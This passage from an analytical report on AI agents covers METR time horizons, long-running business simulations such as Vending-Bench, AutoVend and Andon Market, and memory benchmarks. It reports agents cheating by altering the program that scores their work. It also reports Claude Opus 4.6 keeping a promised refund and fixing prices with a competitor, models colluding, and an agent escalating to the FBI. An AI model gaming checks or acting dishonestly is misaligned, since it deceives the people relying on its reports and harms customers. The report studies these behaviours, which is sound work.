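This is the same as assuming a constant error rate per step, with minutes in place of steps. It predicts fixed ratios between a model's horizons, which are easy to test. The chance of success is 80% when *t* / *H*<sub>50</sub> = log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32, so every model's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon.

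Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. From this, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. For GPT-5, the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures on the older tasks as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. Both models were much less reliable on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

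The next table extends this to tasks of other lengths. The second column uses METR's type of curve, drawn through the two measurements for Opus 4.5, and the third uses Ord's.

| Human time for the task | Curve through METR's two readings | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
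| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The flatter curve means lower success rates on short tasks but much higher ones on long tasks. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would almost never complete a 40-hour task, whereas with METR's type of curve it would succeed more than one time in five. METR had hardly any tasks of that length to check this against.

We would expect a flat curve if tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for the model. Suppose a model's half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%. These figures are invented, but they produce an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the same as Opus 4.5's. The failure rate could therefore be constant within each group of tasks but not across all the tasks together.

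METR's data on GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task, then with six runs per task, it would have always succeeded on only about one task in 64 and always failed on about one in 64.

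This limits how much retrying can improve an agent's reliability. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, and something could pick out a correct answer, three attempts would raise success to 87.5%. With GPT-5's pattern, they would raise it to about 63%, even if the model had a 50% chance on each attempt at every task in the mixed third, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

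The use of human time as a scale may also contribute to the gap. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, thinks METR's whole method rests on a flawed premise, that how long people take on a task shows how hard it is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this link using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He let the data determine how difficulty for AI changes with human time, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty does rise fairly steadily over most of the range, which counts against Marcus, but it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

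An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way. METR fits a curve that has no such stretch, so the 27 minutes is probably less precise than it seems. Fithian's result also means that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier than it looks on METR's chart, and the growth since then is more impressive by comparison.

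The mistake METR corrected in March may also have widened the gap. It involved regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme and usually flattens it. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added after the correction. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so its 80% horizon is at most a quarter as long. If the 50% horizon isn't far above 16 hours, this ratio is closer to Ord's.

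If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours by Ord's ratio, and less than four by the ratio for Opus 4.5. An employer who needs a job done right four times out of five could therefore rely on it only for tasks that would take a person hours, or perhaps a day or two, even among well-defined software tasks like METR's.

### Are the human times right?

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and these largely determine the horizons of the strongest models. Only 5 of them had measured human times, and the other 26 had estimates. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee adds that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

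METR also averages only the times of people who finished a task. Someone who gives up after ten hours would probably have needed longer, so leaving that person out makes the task look shorter than it is and lowers the measured horizon of a model that completes it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

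The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all his variations. This makes sense because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio between two models' horizons doesn't change. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of progress. So an error of that size in METR's times could mean that the models reach a given task length a few months earlier or later than the chart shows.

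An error that grows with task length would distort the results more. If experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take, the best models' horizons are too high and the growth looks too fast. If METR gives the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the error goes the other way. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this second bias and has asked METR for the data.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also criticizes the choice of people METR timed, calling them an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. A small sample does make the times less certain. But the standard compares models with specialists, so timing better-than-average programmers is not a flaw. Faster people make the tasks look shorter, which lowers the models' horizons.

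The more serious problem is that they don't know the project. Like freelancers, they spend part of their time finding out how somebody else's program works. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new employee, not by someone familiar with the code. Naam mentions an estimate that the newcomer may take as much as ten times as long. At that ratio, Astra's week would be half a day's work for the person who normally does it. Similarly, a tax adviser who has known a family company for ten years could settle in an afternoon what would take a newcomer a week.

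### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus understandably objects to the 50% bar, since a professional who failed at half of her tasks wouldn't keep her job for long. METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon properly, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. It adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects stricter horizons to do the same.

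That is a good answer about the trend, but an employer can't use it to judge how long a task she can safely delegate today. The 80% horizon can be a tenth of the 50% horizon or less, as the figures for Opus 4.5 show.

A better defence of the 50% bar is that a model at its 50% horizon is roughly level with a skilled newcomer who has a strict deadline. A task's length is a typical time for the people who complete it, so about half of them take longer. Someone who had to stop after exactly that much time would have about a 50% chance of finishing, or less if we include the people who fail. Outside a test, though, a person who runs out of time can usually ask for another day, while a model may hand in work that is wrong and describe it as finished.

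Cheating makes even the 50% horizon hard to determine. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, such as by changing the program that marks its work. METR looks for cheating runs with software and by hand, and several people review the ones it flags. METR must then decide how to score the cheating runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got three different horizons depending on how it scored them.

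The effect can be large. Suppose an agent succeeds without cheating in 40% of its runs on tasks of a certain length, fails without cheating in 40%, and cheats in 20%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the odds of success shift in the same way for tasks of every length, and the curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's, the horizon doubles between 40% and 50% and again between 50% and 60%. Counting cheating as success then gives a horizon four times as long as counting it as failure, a bigger difference than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 in METR's table.

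Cheating should count as failure under the standard, since a client who asked for a set of accounts has no use for a program that reports them as correct. But an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so the strictest value may underestimate its ability.

### Tidy tasks

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. He acknowledges that METR has been open about this, and quotes its list of differences from real work. A computer has to be able to score the result, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent doesn't work with or compete against anyone else. It rarely has to use a limited resource efficiently, and a mistake seldom has serious consequences. Lee adds that in a real workplace the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

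METR accepts much of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. Naam calculates from internal company data that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, though he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself.

METR responds that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially. Their lengths vary widely, though, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model's horizon were 40 hours in software and a hundred times shorter in another field, it would be 24 minutes in that field. The shorter horizon matters more here because the standard covers every subject, but METR's main chart doesn't show which subjects have it.

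The chart also can't show how an agent copes with the lasting results of its decisions. In most of METR's tasks, an agent that makes a bad decision loses some time and can then try something else. But an agent that runs a shop and orders too much stock in March still has to pay for it in April.

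## What happens when a model runs for weeks or months?

Some work, such as managing a shop, is never finished, and the manager has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. By late 2026, models can keep a simulated business solvent for months, which the models of early 2025 often couldn't. But in one of the newest tests, four of the five models earned less than a simple stock-control rule did, and the agent that manages a real shop in San Francisco needs people to catch its mistakes.

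### Five hundred dollars and a vending machine

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tries out agents in simulated and real businesses. The test gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent can search the web, read and send emails, and check its money and storeroom. For physical work, such as filling the machine or collecting the cash, it has to instruct a second agent, which stands in for a human helper.

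Each simulated day starts with a report of what sold and which emails arrived. To get stock, the agent finds a wholesaler, asks what it sells, and emails an order with the quantities, the delivery address and an account number. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's replies, using information about the real company. The goods arrive a few days later. Customers buy less when prices are high, and sales depend on the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products. Every action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning when it has nothing left to do.

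A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 of them, but it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Nine models attempted this task five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, o3-mini with $907, and the other seven with less than $600. One person who had never seen the task worked on it for five hours and finished with $844. The person finished with less than o3-mini but got through only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini averaged more than 100. The person made about $5 a day, o3-mini about $4 and Sonnet about $14.

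Individual runs varied very widely around the averages. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, while in its best it tracked each product's stock and daily sales and found that weekends were busier.

Most of the bad runs started with the same small mistake. An agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date given in an email, when they would come later that day, so its attempt to fill the machine failed. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when it kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action on one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing the tools it meant to use instead of using them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages.

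Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns began when the context window filled. Sonnet's window filled after 51 days on average, but its sales didn't stop until day 102. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

This is fairly good evidence that long inputs alone didn't cause the breakdowns. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because the oldest messages start to drop out once the context window is full, and an agent may not need the information in them until weeks later. But an agent can also make mistakes without forgetting anything, such as misreading a delivery date.

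### A longer year and more machines

These models and the first version of the test are now obsolete. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the average year-end balance over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

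In a later contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition changes the task, so this balance isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. All of these balances are far below the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

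Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. A post that Backlist reproduces points to an explanation in the system card, the developer's report on testing the model, which found that Opus 4.8 was poor at resisting other agents that tried to exploit it.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a larger business. An agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, at sites including campuses, offices and housing. It starts with 40,000 yuan and no stock, chooses from 1,372 products, and stores what it buys in a shared warehouse. Deliveries take about three days, products expire, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Every model used the same harness, with a notebook that stays intact when the software shortens the conversation.

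The researchers compared the agents with a program that follows textbook rules for managing stock. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, balances the cost of running out against the cost of waste, and refills the machines every week. It uses only information the agents could also see. Each model's results are averages of three runs.

| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation between runs | Profit compared with the rule |
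|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 158% |
| Stock-control rule | 211 | | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 30% |

All 15 runs made a profit, so none collapsed in the way that was common in early 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the rule, and it did so in every run. Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, but on an average day a quarter of its machines were empty, even when the warehouse had products for them.

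In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on. Weather and holidays also changed over those months, so this doesn't prove that the agents got worse at the job. But we would expect a new manager to improve, and there is little sign that the agents did.

AutoVend has no human baseline, and a person working by instinct might well do worse than the rule too. AutoVend also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 Sol's result shows that at least one current model can manage a simulated business well for six months.

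### Project Vend

In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Unlike simulated customers, Anthropic's employees asked for discounts, and by Anthropic's account they talked Claude into granting them, even though employees were nearly all of its customers. Claude also sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

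By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI firms and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that the agents weren't ready to run a business alone. They put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and people had to intervene regularly.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models, better records and a second agent as chief executive. It largely stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and found that the chief executive helped little. Shops run by people have such procedures too, but a competent manager can usually write them without outside help.

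A similar pair of agents did badly in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. They started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Reporters also persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were deliberately trying to manipulate it, which few shopkeepers experience, but most shopkeepers would still have refused to give everything away.

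### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop managed by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed about 20 job applicants. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and had moved to Claude Fable 5 by July, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

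Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) claims that the shop lost $62,000 in four months because Luna fell behind on the rent and approved leave blindly. TIME, which saw some of the shop's management logs, reported a smaller loss. According to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays TIME's account, the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a drop of about $39,000. Mint attributes part of the drop to lenient management and doesn't mention unpaid rent. Since $62,000 is close to the remaining balance, someone may have mistaken the balance for the loss.

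The true loss may be well above $39,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. The shop also has two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026), and at $22 to $24 an hour their wages would come to about the same amount. With few customers, the shop could hardly have covered rent, wages and stock out of $39,000. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the rent is covered for three years, so it may not come out of Luna's account, though Axios wrongly describes Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic.

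Luna relied heavily on people. Andon Labs obtained the permits, employs the staff and sorts out their pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Leah Stamm, an employee, was Luna's main human contact, and separate software alerts the company when Luna breaks its rules. The clerks do all the physical work, and one of them, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "like I'm running the store, and then there's an AI that has a checklist".

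The logs show that Luna needed a lot of steering to decide on its first dismissal. It wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. Someone at Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna recommended a formal warning, and changed this to dismissal only after being asked whether the worker was "really the right fit", a question Petersson admits was leading. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

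Luna also kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and put them on sale, and its rota mistakes closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Backlund says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each task individually but may lack something more strategic.

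The losses are weak evidence of how Luna compares with a person, because a human manager might also have lost money at that rent, and nobody ran a second shop with one for comparison. The lost policy and the rota are better evidence, because a competent manager would rarely make those mistakes in any shop.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff said they would probably explode. Willison (2026) adds in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The café lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before a GPT model took over, according to *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML.

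### Eight hundred hours of Pokémon

Long video games make it easier to see what the harness contributes, because the game stays the same between runs. In 2025 an independent engineer streamed Gemini 2.5 Pro playing all of Pokémon Blue. According to Google's technical report on the model, the first run took about 800 hours, during which the engineer kept improving the harness. A second run with the finished harness took about 400 hours.

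The harness supplied information from the game's memory, kept a map of the places the model had explored, and let the model call on separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve puzzles. Children finish the game without this help, by looking at the screen. Luck also matters, so two runs can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness, but the time fell by half with the same model.

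Chen, Wang and Qu say that one of the main open problems in research on long-running agents is how to divide credit between the model and its harness. Who builds the harness matters when judging whether a model meets the standard. A general-purpose notebook is like one a human manager keeps, but if a person builds a tool for one kind of puzzle, that person has already done part of the thinking.

### What goes wrong, and what has improved

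Models fail in five ways during these runs: they lose track of state, repeat actions, drift from their goals, give in to other people, and fail to recover. The worst examples come from 2025, but all five failures still occur.

Models still often lose track of the current state of their task. Luna's forgotten policy is one example. In AutoVend, Kimi K3 saw that its warehouse held 4,701 items in total and planned 49 deliveries to seven sites. The system rejected all 49 because the warehouse didn't have enough of the particular products Kimi K3 had planned to send. A shop manager would have checked the stock of each product before planning the deliveries.

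Agents also still repeat mistakes. Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times in just over a month, including products that hadn't sold at all in that time. It bought 80 more units of one product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. At Andon Market, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it, whereas a human manager would have needed to be told only once.

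Models now drift from their goals less dramatically than they used to. In one 2025 run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the vending machine's location and looked for permits for a new one, when the problem was that it hadn't filled the machine. In AutoVend, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. It was keeping the shelves full at the expense of profit. A manager would have waited until the machine needed enough stock to justify the trip.

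Models have become better at refusing customers' demands. A visitor to Andon Market in April tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and didn't get a discount. But some models now go too far and act dishonestly to make money. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". It also fixed the price of bottled water with a competitor, which would be illegal in most countries. An honest manager would have paid the refund and refused to fix prices.

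Luna still gives way to its staff. In July an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". An ordinary manager might have excused it once, but would have noted it and asked what happened.

Recovery from mistakes seems to have improved the most. In early 2025 a misread delivery date could end a business, but none of the AutoVend runs collapsed in that way. The agents still don't always learn from a mistake they have corrected. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. After the system rejected the deliveries, the model sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it tried the same four impossible deliveries again.

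## Can the models remember and learn while they work?

A language model doesn't normally change while it works, however long the job lasts. It can keep notes, and tests from 2026 show that access to past work helps, but agents still use only part of what their experience could teach them. Researchers disagree about whether better notes will be enough or the model itself has to keep learning.

### Fixed weights

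A model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. When someone uses the finished model, the computer reads these numbers to work out the next piece of text but doesn't change them. Khoja and Hiscott describe such models as "frozen". If a tax adviser corrects a model's mistake on Monday and opens a new conversation on Tuesday, her correction won't have changed the model.

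According to Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, experience can affect what a model does later in two ways. If θ stands for the weights and *c* for the text in the context window, the model takes action *a* with probability

π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *c*)

As long as the model's weights θ stay fixed, the agent can improve over time only if the harness puts something more useful into the context *c*. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after the original training. Some researchers apply the term only to changes in the weights, while others also count improvements to the agent's notes.

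Developers have good reasons not to change a model's weights as it works. Many customers share one model, so what it learns about one client's taxes could appear in someone else's conversation. New training can also overwrite old skills, a problem researchers described in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

### Substitutes for memory

The simplest substitute is a longer context window, which lets the agent keep everything it has read and written until the window fills. An agent that uses 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in five days. Long contexts also cost more to process, and models tend to use them less well than short ones.

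A harness can instead summarise old text and discard the original. Chen, Wang and Qu note that this lets an agent do a long task with a short window, at some risk to correctness. The risk arises because the summary is written before anyone knows which details will matter. If a client mentions in February that she lived in her flat until 2019, a summary might record only that she owns the flat and rents it out. When she sells it in November, the missing detail could change her tax bill.

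Searchable notes keep the detail, but they help only if the agent searches them. A person often remembers something relevant without trying. Luna, the shop-managing agent, acted on its own attendance policy only after someone told it to search its memory.

Files of instructions avoid this problem because the harness loads them at the start of every session. But they have to stay fairly short, and someone has to remove rules that no longer apply. They can also contain only what someone has managed to put into words, and it is harder to explain how to tell when a client is worried than to write down a filing deadline.

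Retraining on experience takes up no space in the context window and could in principle capture lessons that nobody can write down. But it takes more computing than saving a note, and it needs a signal of which actions were good. Mirtaheri and colleagues also point out that an update that helps with one task can hurt others. A wrong note is also much easier to find and delete than a bad habit trained into the weights.

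### A first month in a tax office

Suppose a tax practice takes on a new employee and an agent on the same day. The agent has a large context window, searchable notes and a file of instructions, but its weights don't change. The table shows what might happen to five lessons.

| Lesson | The employee | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2: how the firm names its files | Gets it wrong a few times, then does it without thinking | Gets it right every time once the rule is in its instructions |
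| Day 4: a client lived in her flat until 2019 | Forgets the year but remembers that there was something about the flat | Has the exact year, if it made a note and looks for it |
| Week 2: the partner says a letter is too long | Writes shorter letters and gradually learns which points the partner cares about | Writes "keep letters to one page" in its instructions and also shortens a letter that needs three |
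| Week 3: the tax office changes a form | Uses the old form once out of habit | Finds notes about both forms and may follow the wrong one |
| Week 4: she and the agent have each prepared thirty returns | Notices at a glance when a figure looks odd | Checks for the oddities it has noted, and otherwise sees the thirty-first return much as it saw the first |

The agent remembers facts better than the employee, and the firm can copy its notes to twenty other agents in a second, which it cannot do with an employee's memory. The employee does better when a lesson has to change how she sees the next case.

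After a month, the difference between the employee and the agent might not matter much. A firm could prefer the agent because it doesn't misfile letters. Over a year, the employee's advantage should grow, because she will have seen hundreds of cases and the agent can reread only some of its past cases. This is a prediction, and existing tests cover much shorter periods.

### Learning rules from a document

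An agent that relies on notes must be able to learn from text. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 documents containing material that models could hardly have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an invented product. Experts spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks. The 1,899 tasks need no outside research, and a model solved fewer than 1% of them without the document.

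With the document, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In one task, a user in a hurry asks for a drone delivery of hazardous goods and demands a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro refused because the manual contains no such command. But the alternative it proposed left out the drone's number and the request for airspace clearance that the manual requires.

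The scoring makes the results look worse than they are. An answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist that averages 16.6 items. If items were independent and equally hard, a model that met 92% of them would solve about 25% of the tasks, since 0.92<sup>16.6</sup> ≈ 0.25. GPT-5.1 may therefore have got most of each answer right, which is very different from learning less than a quarter of the material. A mostly correct answer can still fail a client, though, if it leaves out an essential form.

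Missing information doesn't explain the failures either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the checklist requirements it examined to the task or the document, most of them to explicit statements. The twelve methods it tested for helping models use the documents did little better than supplying the whole text. According to Dou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 overlooked relevant material in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62%, and many answers did both. All the models did worse as the input got longer, and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest.

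These models are about a year old, and their successors have probably improved. There is also no human baseline, and a person given a 60-page legal code and a strict checklist would miss things too.

### Memory across sessions

Other benchmarks spread the information over many conversations. LoCoMo tests models on answering questions about very long exchanges and summarising the events in them. LongMemEval tests whether a model can combine facts from different sessions, keep up when a fact changes, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. These skills are useful, but *Continual Learning Exam* argues that such tests measure whether a model can answer questions about the past, not whether remembering improves its later work.

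MemoryArena comes closer to real work because its tasks depend on one another. For example, an agent that learns a user's preferences while browsing the web has to apply them later when it makes a plan.

### Improving from one task to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured improvement directly. In one of its six series of tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews that uses cryptic names, such as "vrf" for a verified purchase. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods, but this isn't in the instructions. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores more if it makes fewer. An agent that remembers what it has learned should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

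A rising score could simply mean that the later questions are easier. The researchers therefore ran each system twice on the same questions, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. If *r*<sub>with</sub> and *r*<sub>without</sub> are the average scores and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score, then

gain = (*r*<sub>with</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>) / (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>)

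An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained. The table compares an agent that keeps its full history with one that updates a notepad as it works.

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

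The 25.4% gain was the highest of any system. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats systems built to manage memory. This is true of the best scores, but not in general. The notepad did slightly better than full history with Gemini, and Mem0, a program that stores facts and retrieves relevant ones, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, practically the same as full history did. The margins of error are several points wide. The comparison also favours full history because these series have only tens of tasks, whereas a year's history would be too long to fit.

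The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Learning was clearest in forecasting sales and in tracking radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods. In poker, in analysing medical studies and in working on an unfamiliar program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history gained very little. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback contradicted it. On the first task after conditions changed, GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no advantage over the same model starting from nothing.

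The ranking includes no people, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that models learn a quarter as well as people. Experts judged that the tasks could be learned, but a person might not reach the maximum score in 40 questions either.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses work closer to that of the tax office. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 series of five assignments, and each series is for one professional role. In one series, an agent helps a team whose chip uses an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect the chip, uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security, and writes a notice for customers about chips already on sale. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. It can keep notes and reusable procedures throughout a series, but its weights stay fixed.

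The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it could revise failed work once, and finished 28 of the 120 series. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2%. Assignments that an agent never reached count as failures in these totals. Opus 5 passed the second assignment in 66% of the series where it had passed the first. Its pass rates on the third, fourth and fifth assignments, among the series that reached them, were 69%, 85% and 70%.

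If the agent were losing track of its earlier work, we might expect these rates to fall, but they don't. But the series that last longest are probably the ones the model finds easiest, so the steady rates don't prove that it learns either. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to erase the agent's notes before each series and compare the results. Until someone does that, we can use the exam to judge how well agents do connected work, but we can learn little from it about how much experience helps them.

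It does show that the harness matters. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw, but the two harnesses may differ in more than how they handle memory.

Two other tests are designed to isolate the effect of experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks and compares agents that build up a collection of skills with agents that do each task separately. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines how an agent's earlier work changes its approach to its next machine-learning experiment.

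### Updating the weights on the job

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two ways of learning under equal conditions. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software library, using one set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to one database. They scored each task on attempts the model made before learning from it, so only experience from earlier tasks could raise the score.

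The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any learning and 49.4% of the time with earlier attempts in its context. The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely, and success rose to 51.6%. This training changed only a small set of additional weights, while the original ones stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning helped on average with all four ways of choosing which attempts to keep in context, so the small improvement probably isn't luck. A second training method, in which the model learns from a version of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the feedback, had mixed effects.

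In the records of the runs, the model looked up fewer things when it had past attempts in its context. This saved time, but the model also often skipped checks that the new task needed. The extra reinforcement learning seems to have restored many of those checks without bringing back the unnecessary lookups.

The experiment was very different from a year of office work. The model made 16 simultaneous attempts at a task, and a program scored each one, whereas a tax adviser sends a letter once and may never find out whether a different one would have been better. Each setting had at most 44 tasks, and such a small model may learn differently from Claude Opus 5.5. Asawa and colleagues tested larger models but didn't update their weights. No public experiment seems to show that a leading model can keep learning for months in one job by updating its weights without losing other skills.

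### Should a memory test allow notes?

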